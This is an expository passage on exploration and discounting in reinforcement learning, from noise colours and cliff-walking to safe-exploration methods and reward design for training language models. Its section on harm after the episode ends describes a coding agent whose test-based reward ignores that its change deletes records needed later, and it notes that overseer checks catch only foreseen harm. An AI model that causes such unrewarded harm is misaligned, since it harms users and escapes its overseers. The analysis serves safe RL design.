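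López and Cruz then trained 6,000 SAC agents on four tasks for a simulated arm or hand, with 30 runs per task for each of 50 kinds of noise. The agents received a reward of −1 on every step until they succeeded. The table combines their results for the three best-known colours of noise.

| Noise | Reach of the untrained gripper | Jerkiness in training, relative to white | Success rate averaged over training, reaching task |
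|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Pink | 47.0 cm | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Red | 61.4 cm | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain in learning came from the reaching task. When the robot had to turn a block in its hand, no colour of noise differed significantly from white noise. When it had to pick up a block and place it elsewhere, it learned significantly more slowly with 15 of the 48 alternatives than with white noise. López and Cruz suggest that lasting noise can hold the gripper open or closed for long periods, so the robot rarely discovers how to grasp. On average across the four tasks, none of the alternatives led to a significantly higher final success rate than white noise, and the robot learned least efficiently with gSDE.

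López and Cruz recommend red noise for training robot arms because, in their simulations, it was the smoothest option and agents learned as well with it as with pink noise. They think red noise did better here than in the standard tests behind the pink-noise recommendation because their episodes last only 50 to 100 steps, while episodes in those tests can last 1,000. They also limited how slowly the noise could vary, which stops red noise from becoming an almost constant push. Their agents also learned from failed attempts by treating the state they had reached as the goal, so success may have depended less on how far the noise carried them.

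Noise that is correlated over time can also change which policy is best while the noise is on. *Pink Noise LQR* (2024) finds that in a simple model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, such noise affects both the expected cost and the optimal policy.

### Where random action fails

Suppose an agent must choose correctly between left and right 20 times in a row, and the correct choice varies from state to state. A wrong choice sends it back to the start, and it receives a reward only after the twentieth correct choice. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ (about a million) attempts, which takes about 2.1 million steps. Each additional choice doubles the number of steps. The agent learns nothing useful before its first success, because every failed attempt brings the same reward of zero.

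A small penalty for each correct choice makes the agent far less likely to complete the chain, because it learns to prefer the wrong choice in every state, just as the car in Mountain-Car can learn to stand still. With ε-greedy action selection at ε = 0.1, the agent then makes the correct choice only 5 per cent of the time, so it completes the chain about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

Correlated noise helps if it happens to match the task. Suppose an agent tosses a coin once to choose left or right, then repeats that action for 20 steps. It would succeed half the time if "right" were correct in every state, but never if the correct action alternated between left and right.

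### Directing exploration to what is unknown

An agent can finish the chain quickly if it keeps track of what it has tried. One method is optimism, which gives every untried action the highest possible value. An optimistic agent that remembers where each action led, and uses this to plan, returns to the farthest state it has reached and tries an action there. If the action is wrong, the agent goes back to the start, returns to the same state and takes the other action. It can be wrong at most once in each state, so it needs at most 21 attempts and 230 steps.

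A simpler version just starts the table of values too high and lets experience bring them down. Poole and Mackworth warn that this takes a long time to converge, and that if outcomes are random, a good action may have one bad result and never get another chance. The upper confidence bound deals with this by adding a bonus that depends on how often the agent has tried each action:

Q(s,a) + C√(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

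N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a there, and C is a constant suited to the scale of the rewards. The agent takes the action with the highest total. In the two-action example, suppose B gave no reward on its first try and the agent has since taken A twice. With C = 4.24, A scores 1 + 3.14 = 4.14 and B scores 0 + 4.45 = 4.45, so the agent tries B again on the next step. Under ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.1, it would take 20 steps on average to try B again. The bonus for B shrinks each time the agent tries B and grows slowly while the agent takes other actions, so unlucky early rewards can't make the agent abandon B permanently.

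An agent in a large environment rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits doesn't work. Instead, the agent can estimate how unfamiliar a state is and add this estimate to the reward as a novelty bonus. For example, it can train a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is small for states like those the agent has often seen and large for new ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

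Randomised value functions scale their randomness to the agent's uncertainty. In the two-action case this is Thompson sampling. Poole and Mackworth give a version that adds a random draw, multiplied by C/√N(s,a), to each action's estimate and takes the action with the highest result, where N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. With C = 3, an estimate of 1 for A after nine tries and 0 for B after one, the agent takes B 38 per cent of the time. If the estimates have not changed after 100 tries of each, it takes B less than 1 per cent of the time.

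For longer tasks, the agent draws a value function at random from those that fit its experience and follows it for a whole episode. If that function gives a high value to an unexplored state 20 steps away, all 20 actions lead towards it. With ε-greedy choice, the agent would have to pick the right action by chance at each step.

### Agents that never escaped

When episodes restart, the agent escapes a bad state without having to find the way out. In the five tasks that Wan and colleagues ran without resets, the robot could get from any state to any other, except for some states it only passes through at the beginning. But in three of them (Swimmer, the humanoid that has to stand up, and a four-legged robot called SpecialAnt), none of the four algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs.

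They then returned the robot to a starting position with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. The table shows how much the best of these probabilities increased the margin over random actions.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Humanoid standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| SpecialAnt | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |

Choosing the best of three probabilities somewhat favours the resets, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But Wan and colleagues also looked at which states the robots had visited. In a typical DDPG run, the humanoid's height and orientation stayed in one small, low-reward region for a long time. A way out existed, but the action noise was too weak to move the humanoid out. Random resets occasionally did so.

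Unlike the humanoid, which needed to explore more widely, Swimmer needed a smaller set of states to explore. With TD3, the robot kept turning in the same direction, and the recorded angle of its front tip drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, in the first million steps. Each full turn returned the robot to the same physical position but gave the network a new input value. When Wan and colleagues wrapped the angle to stay between −π and π, the margin over random actions grew by 1,608 per cent for DDPG, 347 per cent for TD3 and 1,027 per cent for SAC, without any resets.

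### Why a short horizon weakens exploration

Discounting can make a discovery almost worthless to an agent, even though random actions can still lead to it. In Denis's choice between staying for a small reward and walking to a larger one, suppose the reward is 0.1 per step for staying and 1 per step at a place 100 steps away. At γ = 0.99, going there is worth 36.6 and staying is worth 10. At γ = 0.9, going there is worth 0.0003 and staying is worth 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 that reached the distant place once through random actions would not learn to go back after returning to its starting point.

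Directed exploration depends on γ even more, because the agent decides in advance whether an unknown place is worth visiting. Suppose it knows that no reward exceeds 1 per step and assumes that an unknown place gives that maximum. It then goes to a place d steps away only if γ^d is greater than 0.1, which limits it to places within 21 steps at γ = 0.9, 229 at γ = 0.99 and 2,301 at γ = 0.999.

If the agent expects to find the higher reward only half the time and otherwise has to walk back, the limits fall to 15 steps at γ = 0.9 and 162 at γ = 0.99. A novelty bonus doesn't remove the problem, because the agent discounts the bonus too. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 for reaching a new state 50 steps away is worth 0.005 at the start. A designer can give the bonus its own discount factor, closer to 1, so that the agent looks farther ahead for new states than for reward. But if γ for the reward stays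 at 0.9, the agent will still discount most of the value of any distant rewards it found once the bonus has worn off.

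## What does exploration cost when mistakes cannot be undone?

Exploration noise makes an agent take actions it already rates as bad, and some of those actions do damage. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate this with the cliff-walking problem in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between the two corners are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which has a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted, so the best possible score is −13, from one step up, eleven to the right along the edge and one down.

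At ε = 0.1, the agent picks one of its four moves at random on one step in ten. Its chance of stepping off each edge cell is therefore 0.1 × 1/4, or 0.025. Its chance of falling somewhere along the ten cells is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent.

### Why Q-learning walks along the edge and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning updates the value of a step along the edge using the best next action, and stepping off is never the best action. A fall lowers only the table entry for stepping down from that cell, so falls never lower the value of walking along the edge. Q-learning therefore learns the edge path, which is right for an agent that has stopped exploring.

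Sarsa updates its value estimates using the action the agent takes next. On an edge cell, that action makes the agent fall once in 40 steps. Each fall carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start, so each edge cell lowers the value of the path by nearly 3, and all ten together lower it by nearly 30. Taking the top row adds only four steps, so Sarsa learns a safer path through the upper part of the grid.

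Sutton and Barto report that Q-learning scores worse than Sarsa during training, even though it has learned the values of the better path. The averages below are calculated from the rules of the task, for agents that have settled on each path.

| Path | Steps | Score without noise | Average score at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge (Q-learning) | 13 | −13 | about −50 |
| Along the top row (Sarsa) | 17 | −17 | about −22 |

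If ε falls gradually to zero, both algorithms end up walking along the edge. The shortest way to avoid the edge is to walk one row higher, which takes two extra steps. By a rough calculation, this detour stops being worthwhile when ε drops below about 0.0075, or one random step in 130.

In *On-Policy Learning*, Poole and Mackworth show a similar switch in another grid task. From one state, the agent can go right, or go up towards a state where a random step is very dangerous.

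| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, with any amount of exploration | 19.48 | 23.28 |
| Sarsa, exploring on 10% of steps | 13.04 | 13.95 |
| Sarsa, exploring on 20% of steps | 9.27 | 7.90 |

With 20 per cent exploration, going right is the better choice for the policy the agent actually follows. Poole and Mackworth recommend Sarsa for agents that keep exploring in the world, and suggest Q-learning for agents that learn beforehand and then stop exploring.

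Lowering ε doesn't make the learning itself safe. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Sarsa converges to the optimal values if its rate of random actions falls toward zero but it still explores infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan's guarantee for Q-learning also requires infinite exploration. On the edge, exploring includes stepping off, so an agent that meets this requirement falls infinitely often. In this task it can start again after each fall. If a fall destroyed the agent, fewer than half of the agents walking the edge at ε = 0.1 would survive three crossings.

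### Noise, preference or ignorance

A Q-learning agent that walks along the cliff edge falls only because of random steps, so it stops falling once its designer turns the noise off. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) compares Q-learning agents on a cliff task at ε = 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Scores were lower with more noise, and the agent with no noise still found an optimal path. It could do so because every reward in the task is negative, so Q-values that start at zero overestimate untried actions and lead the agent to try them.

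Turning off exploration noise does not change an agent's learned preference for the risk. The warehouse robot at γ = 0.9 will keep hurrying without the noise. Chen's Q-learning agent acted at random on half of its training steps, yet it still learned to gamble near catastrophe in the decline example. To change such a preference, the designer has to change the discount factor, the reward or the constraints.

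An agent can also be harmed by a danger it has not yet observed. Suppose a cell on the top row gives way once in 1,000 crossings. After 200 crossings, there is an 82 per cent chance that the agent has never seen it give way, so the agent is likely to value the path as if it were safe. Lowering ε or raising γ cannot correct this.

A designer can distinguish these causes by running the trained agent without noise. If the harm disappears, noise caused it. If the harm continues, the designer can check the agent's value estimate for the harmful action. An estimate that correctly includes the harm indicates that the agent prefers the action despite the harm. If the estimate omits the harm, this indicates that the agent never learned about it or has lost what it learned.

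### Why agents learn badly about rare disasters

Suppose a shortcut gives 0.5 more reward than the ordinary route but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that reduces the reward by 1,000. On average, the shortcut is worse by 0.5. A Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate by about 100 after one accident, but about 50 safe uses bring the estimate back above that of the ordinary route. With two routes and ε = 0.1, these 50 uses take about 1,000 steps. The agent then takes the shortcut almost every time until the next accident, which comes after 1,000 uses on average. It therefore spends about half its time on the worse route, however long it trains.

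A smaller learning rate averages over more tries, but the agent then needs more tries to learn. To be reasonably sure that the shortcut is worse, the agent has to take it about 16,000 times and have about 16 accidents. If the first accident destroys the agent, it can't learn the risk this way.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) gives the example of a car that earns more reward by speeding but may occasionally skid on a slippery road. The paper explains that an agent learning from samples needs many more of them to represent such rare losses accurately. Methods for improving the worst outcomes have the same difficulty. They often measure conditional value at risk, which is the average result in the worst few per cent of runs. With 1,000 runs, an average over the worst 1 per cent uses only ten of them.

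Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, estimate this average by fitting a statistical model to all losses beyond a threshold, which makes better use of the scarce data. They tested the method on a problem with a known solution and then on a financial hedging problem with rare extreme market movements. But such a model can only extend a pattern already in the data, and there may be no pattern if an accident has no milder versions.

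Agents can sometimes learn the risk of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) finds that temporal-difference learning can predict rare events from data covering much less time than the event typically takes to occur. In the example of the machine that is ruined by five faults in a row, the full sequence is very rare, but each fault in it has a probability of 1 in 10. An agent that could start a few hundred times at each stage would learn these five probabilities and could combine them to get the right overall risk. This only helps if the danger builds up through states that the agent has visited, which it doesn't when a car skids without warning.

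### Agents that forget dangers

Even an agent that has learned about a danger may forget it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network. As an agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, the states near the catastrophe make up a shrinking share of the network's training data. Each update can also change the network's value estimates for states it isn't currently training on. Its estimates for the dangerous states may therefore drift upwards until the agent returns to them.

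The simplest test is a game called Adventure Seeker. The agent's position on a hill is a number between 0 and 1, and each move shifts it by 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases as the agent climbs, but the agent dies if it goes past either end. The best policy is to climb to some point near the top and turn back. The DQN quickly learned a policy close to this one, but as training continued, it alternated between that policy and always moving right, and it kept dying at a constant rate.

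A large penalty for dying stops working once the network no longer trains on the fatal moves, and a DQN normally stores only a limited amount of recent experience. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling past failures more often, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. An on-policy version based on Sarsa had the same problem, so off-policy learning wasn't the cause.

Their own method adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. This number is called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model always trains on equal numbers of both, and catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep every dangerous state. The agent then updates its values towards

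r + max_b Q(s′,b) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the size of the fear penalty. (Lipton and colleagues write the formula without a discount factor.) The penalty doesn't fade when the agent stops having accidents, because the fear model goes on training on the old ones.

With a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. In early trials with a short fear radius, some agents with a fear model survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others did badly. The unsuccessful fear models predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues increased the radius to 20.

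The fear model also raised the score in three Atari games. In Asteroids the agent also lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest it lost about as many as before and used its extra skill to score more points. So a fear penalty doesn't always reduce the number of catastrophes.

Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share q of its time in dangerous states, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λq. For λ = 40 and q = 0.001, this is 0.04 per step. The method still needs some catastrophes to learn from, and someone has to label them as catastrophes. It may also fail where a single action can cause a disaster from any state, because there is then no approach to the danger for the model to recognise. The networks in the Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole tests had only one hidden layer of 128 units, so the results don't show how quickly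 much larger networks forget.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, propose a fear signal that doesn't require the agent to have died first. The agent stores a few example sequences of images that lead to a bad end, much as a child learns from a parent's warning, and receives a negative reward when its recent experience resembles them. In a simulated street where stepping off the pavement ends the episode without any penalty, the agent learned to stay on the pavement. Changing the threshold at which the fear response starts produced behaviour that Sanchez and colleagues compare to anxiety disorders. Their method differs from that of Lipton and colleagues, and they tested it in only one environment, so their results don't confirm the earlier ones.

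### Training in simulation

An agent can safely make mistakes in a simulator, but no simulator matches the world exactly. Designers often train an agent across many simulators with different physical properties, such as friction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy can meet a safety limit on average across these simulators and still break it in reality. The paper bounds the real safety cost by the simulated cost plus a term for the simulators' errors. This term contains the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, because small errors at each step can add up over the horizon.

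Their method raises the safety cost wherever the simulators' predictions differ. Suppose three simulators predict a robot's next position as 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The variance is 0.04, so with a weight of 5 the method adds 0.2 to the cost of that step. If all three predict 1.0, it adds nothing. As and colleagues report that policies trained this way met their safety limits on two real robots without any training on those robots.

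The guarantee assumes that the gap between the simulators and reality is limited, and that the penalty is large enough to cover it. If every simulator leaves out the same patch of ice, their predictions will match but be wrong. The method can also make the agent avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

### Limiting the expected number of violations

Another approach is to let the agent learn in the real world but limit the harm it is expected to cause, measured for example by the number of collisions per run. An agent with an expected limit of one accident per 1,000 runs can still have about ten accidents over 10,000 training runs. Many methods also meet the limit only at the end of training, if at all. Yun and colleagues point out that policies trained this way may perform well in tests but have no formal guarantee, so they can still fail catastrophically in use.

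*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, bounds violations during training with high probability. The bound holds throughout training if the first policy is safe. Otherwise, the violation shrinks towards the same level, but the agent can do harm in the meantime. A designer therefore needs to start with a safe policy, which may be difficult to find for a new task.

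### Blocking unsafe actions

A designer can also check each action before the agent carries it out. Yun and colleagues' method blocks any action that would rule out a safe return. It had no violations in their test on a drone whose state consists of ten numbers, a size at which explicitly calculating the full set of safe states is often impractical. But the method needs a known, deterministic model of how the controlled system moves, which a learning agent usually doesn't have.

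The method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works without a known model. The agent draws several models that could explain its data and acts only in ways that satisfy the safety constraints in all of them. If four models predict that a robot will stop before a wall and a fifth predicts a collision, the agent has to choose something else. As more data rule out the fifth model, more actions become available. Vignola and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning with high probability if the system meets certain regularity conditions, and they report safe exploration on real robots. The agent's safety depends on the sampled models covering what can really happen.

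### Falling back on a cautious policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy that is safe but not very good, which might come from a simulator or old data. Before each exploratory action, the agent adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below a fixed budget, the agent takes the action; otherwise it switches to the cautious policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 6 so far, it would take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, but not one with an estimated further cost of 5.

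The agent plans its exploration inside a learned model of the world. Whenever it would have to switch to the cautious policy, the simulated run ends and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. This encourages the agent to find behaviour that stays within the budget and earns more than the cautious policy.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its safety budget in every training episode. They also report that it was safer and earned more reward than competing methods on standard benchmarks, and they tested it on real hardware. The proof requires the cautious policy to be safe in every model that is plausible at the start, and the uncertainty estimates of the agent's model to be accurate. The method discounts safety costs, so it has the same weakness against distant harm as other discounted risk limits.

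## How are discounting and exploration set when language models are trained?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model writes an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, and the answer receives a reward only at that point. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

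Every episode ends, so the sum of rewards is finite even without discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values.

The most common algorithm in recent work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer with reward r gets an advantage of

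A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two of eight answers are correct, the advantage is 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the rest. Training then makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. With γ = 1, the first token gets as much credit as the last.

An older algorithm, PPO, does learn a value function, and it multiplies evidence from l steps ahead by (γλ)^l, where λ is a second factor between 0 and 1. Distant rewards can therefore fade even at γ = 1. With λ = 0.95, a final reward has a direct weight of only 0.006 for a token 100 steps earlier. An accurate value function fully makes up for the lost weight, but an untrained one doesn't. Yang and colleagues describe a remedy, VC-PPO, which trains the value function in advance and uses separate values of λ for it and the policy.

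### Discounting makes short answers more valuable

With γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens is worth about 0.135 times as much as an immediate one, and a correct answer of 500 tokens about 0.61 times as much. Even if the longer answer is always correct, the shorter one therefore has the higher expected value if it is correct more than about 22 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.9999, this threshold rises to about 86 per cent.

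If only correctness matters, this preference for short answers is a mistake caused by the discount. But long answers cost time and computing power, so a designer may want some of it. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use γ for this purpose. They show that when γ is close to 1, a policy's value is approximately

p · (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

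where p is its probability of success and L the average length of its successful answers. As γ approaches 1, the second factor matters only between policies with equal p. A Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore as accurate as possible and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest successful answers.

Suppose a model can choose between three methods. Two are correct 90 per cent of the time and use 300 and 600 tokens, and the third is correct 80 per cent of the time but uses only 100 tokens. With any γ below 1, the 300-token method has a higher expected discounted reward than the 600-token method. But if γ is below about 0.9994, the 100-token method has the highest expected discounted reward, and choosing it lowers accuracy.

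Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for correctness by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and left a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

They trained two smaller models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They trained two larger models on part of another collection, DeepScaleR, and tested those on other exams. The table shows some of the results.

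| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
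| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OlympiadBench | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Across all their tests, answers became 13 to 43 per cent shorter with little change in accuracy. Accuracy stayed stable partly because they tried several values of γ for each model and, among those that didn't lower accuracy in training, kept the one that gave the shortest answers. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there amounts to fewer than two more solved problems. When they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could reduce its accuracy.

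GRPO can push a model strongly towards short answers even when γ is extremely close to 1. Suppose a group contains four correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. Without discounting, all four have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. At γ = 0.9999, their rewards range from 0.99 to 0.96, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small gap into advantages of about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. At γ = 0.99999, the advantages are almost the same. Ayoub and colleagues warn that discounting can make a model learn to stop early and forget how to reason, and they add a penalty for moving too quickly away from a recent version of the model.

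Most other methods keep γ = 1 and control length through the reward, for example by subtracting a small penalty for each token. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty as equivalent to discounting. The two differ on hard problems, because discounting leaves the reward for a wrong answer at zero, while a per-token penalty makes it more negative the longer the answer is. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem in 2,000 tokens and no chance of solving it faster. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, trying is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so it's better to give up immediately. With γ = 0.999 and no penalty, trying is worth 0.1 × 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0135, so it's better than giving up.

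The right γ also depends on how long the answers are. If a model needs 50,000 tokens, γ has to be about 0.999998 for a correct answer to keep 90 per cent of its value.

### Discounting by uncertainty

Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, let the discount depend on how unsure the model is. They measure the entropy of its choice at each token on a scale from 0 to 1, add up these values from the start of the answer, and multiply the update for each token by

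e^(−α · sum of entropies so far)

with α = 0.5. If the entropy averages 0.01, a token's weight has fallen to 0.37 after 200 tokens and to 0.14 after 400. This reduces the influence of later tokens on the update, whereas an ordinary discount reduces the credit that early tokens get for a final reward. In a second version, only answers with below-average rewards are subject to the discount, so that the model learns fully from its successes.

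The evidence for either version is weak. On 500 GSM8K problems, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 84.6 per cent after training with ordinary GRPO, 84.8 with the first version and 84.6 with the second, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. The model had also scored 84.6 per cent before this training, though Chawla and colleagues lowered that figure by 1.5 points to allow for differences in prompt format. A smaller model scored 68.6 per cent with the second version and 66.0 with ordinary GRPO, a difference that is also within the margin of error.

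Chawla and colleagues emphasise stability instead. The larger model's reward varied 3.6 times less during training with the second version than with GRPO, but the smaller model's reward varied more. For both model sizes, the variance figures for GRPO and the first version are identical to every printed digit, which suggests a copying error.

### Discounting by turn

An agent that uses tools works in turns, and in each turn it writes something and receives the result. If each turn is one action, the designer can discount by turn instead of by token. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way to write fast programs for graphics processors. During training, the model had four turns per task, and after each one it was told whether its program worked and how fast it ran. A correct program scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation,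 and an incorrect one scored 0. The reward for each turn was the discounted sum of the scores from that turn onwards.

Giving each turn only its own score failed to reward poor early programs that led to good later ones. Giving every turn the best score of the whole attempt ignored what each turn had contributed. Baronio and colleagues therefore rewarded each turn with a discounted sum of its own score and later ones, comparing γ = 0.4 with γ = 0.8. They also tried using the highest discounted score instead of the sum. The model trained using the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns of testing, although it did worse on the first turn.

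A γ of 0.4 gives an effective horizon of less than two turns. Suppose the model can either write a correct program of standard speed every turn, scoring 1.3 each time, or work on a redesign that scores nothing until the fourth turn. With γ = 0.4, the redesign has to run about 33 times as fast as the standard program to match its discounted return, and with γ = 0.8 about 7 times. The final evaluation counts only the fastest program, so any redesign faster than the standard program would improve the result. As in the Tetris experiments, a short horizon worked well in practice even though it undervalues some good plans.

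The web research agent in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is also trained with a per-step discount. If the agent finds the correct answer in T steps, step i gets a reward of r · γ^(T−i), where r is the reward for the outcome. If γ were 0.95, the first step would get 0.63r in a 10-step attempt and 0.38r in a 20-step one. Moonshot AI applies the discount only to correct attempts. If failure carried a negative reward, discounting it would make long failures better than short ones.

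### Long tasks without a discount

When γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, every action in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including the useless ones. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) explains why this makes training unstable over many turns. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of success at the start, and a good web search raises it to 80 per cent. GRPO still compares the final outcome with the average success rate at the start. If the attempt succeeds, each later action therefore gets credit for raising the chance from 30 to 100 per cent, even though the search had already raised it to 80. The paper's method groups actions by meaning and gives more credit to those that resemble actions in successful attempts.

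*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the probability of success after each step, and uses the change in this prediction as credit. If the prediction goes from 0.40 to 0.70, then to 0.55, and the task then succeeds, the three steps receive credits of +0.30, −0.15 and +0.45. This part of the credit has no discount factor because the prediction already refers to the final outcome. A separate setting can still give later changes less weight.

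These predictions are hard to learn. Liu and colleagues found that with ordinary PPO, the value function's ranking of alternative actions was close to chance for steps far from the end. Their method therefore relies less on predicted success when recent predictions have been poor. It improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the other reinforcement learning methods they tested.

The success signal becomes rarer as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 parts and the model completes each with probability 0.8, about one attempt in 87 succeeds. With 40 parts, about one in 7,500 does. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that the number of attempts needed for a clear learning signal grows exponentially with the number of parts.

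Their method gives partial credit. It extracts the main intermediate results from one reference solution per task and rewards the model for each one it reaches. A correct final answer counts as reaching all of them, so a model that solves the task a different way still gets full credit. On mathematics problems that the model almost never solved, it improved with partial credit but not with the final reward alone.

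Fu and colleagues prove that partial credit leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that some policy is practically certain to succeed. Otherwise, partial credit can change which policy is best. For example, a task might have five results, including the answer, each worth one point. If one policy always reaches the four results other than the answer, it scores 4. If another reaches all five half the time and none of them otherwise, it averages 2.5. Partial credit therefore favors the first policy, even though it never solves the task.

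A designer can also keep the reward at the end and make the tasks longer in stages. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains in which each problem uses the previous answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Its accuracy rose from 6.7 to 18.8 per cent on chains of four and from 3.6 to 9.8 per cent on chains of five. Training only on chains of five did not improve accuracy on long chains, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from them.

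*Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) defends giving rewards only at the end. It argues that such training seems limited because of practices like shortening tasks, removing hard ones and reusing outdated attempts, which leave the model with few complete attempts in which it recovers from its own mistakes.

### Harm after the end of the episode

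Setting γ to 1 gives equal weight to every step in the episode but no weight to steps after it. In Ayoub and colleagues' formal model, the end token leads to a state where the reward is always zero. An undiscounted agent can therefore still ignore harm that occurs after the episode ends.

In the delayed catastrophe, suppose the disaster comes after 100 steps but training episodes last only 50. The ruinous option then earns twice as much as the careful one during training, however large the later loss is. With discounting instead of a cutoff, a large enough loss could still change the choice.

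A language model's training episodes often end early. If each reply is an episode, training gives no weight to what the user does after reading it. A programming agent whose reward depends on passing a set of tests gets the same reward whether or not its change also deletes records that someone will need next month.

A designer can make the reward reflect effects that come after an episode by having a checker or a person estimate them before it ends. As with the approval scores in MONA, this covers only the harm that the overseer foresees. Longer episodes cover more of the real consequences, but they make successes rarer and credit harder to assign. A trained model may still take later harm into account, since it may have learned caution from the text it was first trained on. But reinforcement learning that scores only what happens within the episode does not train it to avoid harm that comes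 afterward.

### Exploring by sampling

A language model explores mainly by sampling its tokens from a softmax distribution, and the temperature sets how random the sampling is. Baronio and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 in both training and testing.

Small risks add up over a long answer. If each token has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a mistake that spoils the reasoning, an answer of 2,000 tokens has a 13.5 per cent chance of containing no such mistake. A higher temperature therefore makes answers more varied but also more likely to contain nonsense.

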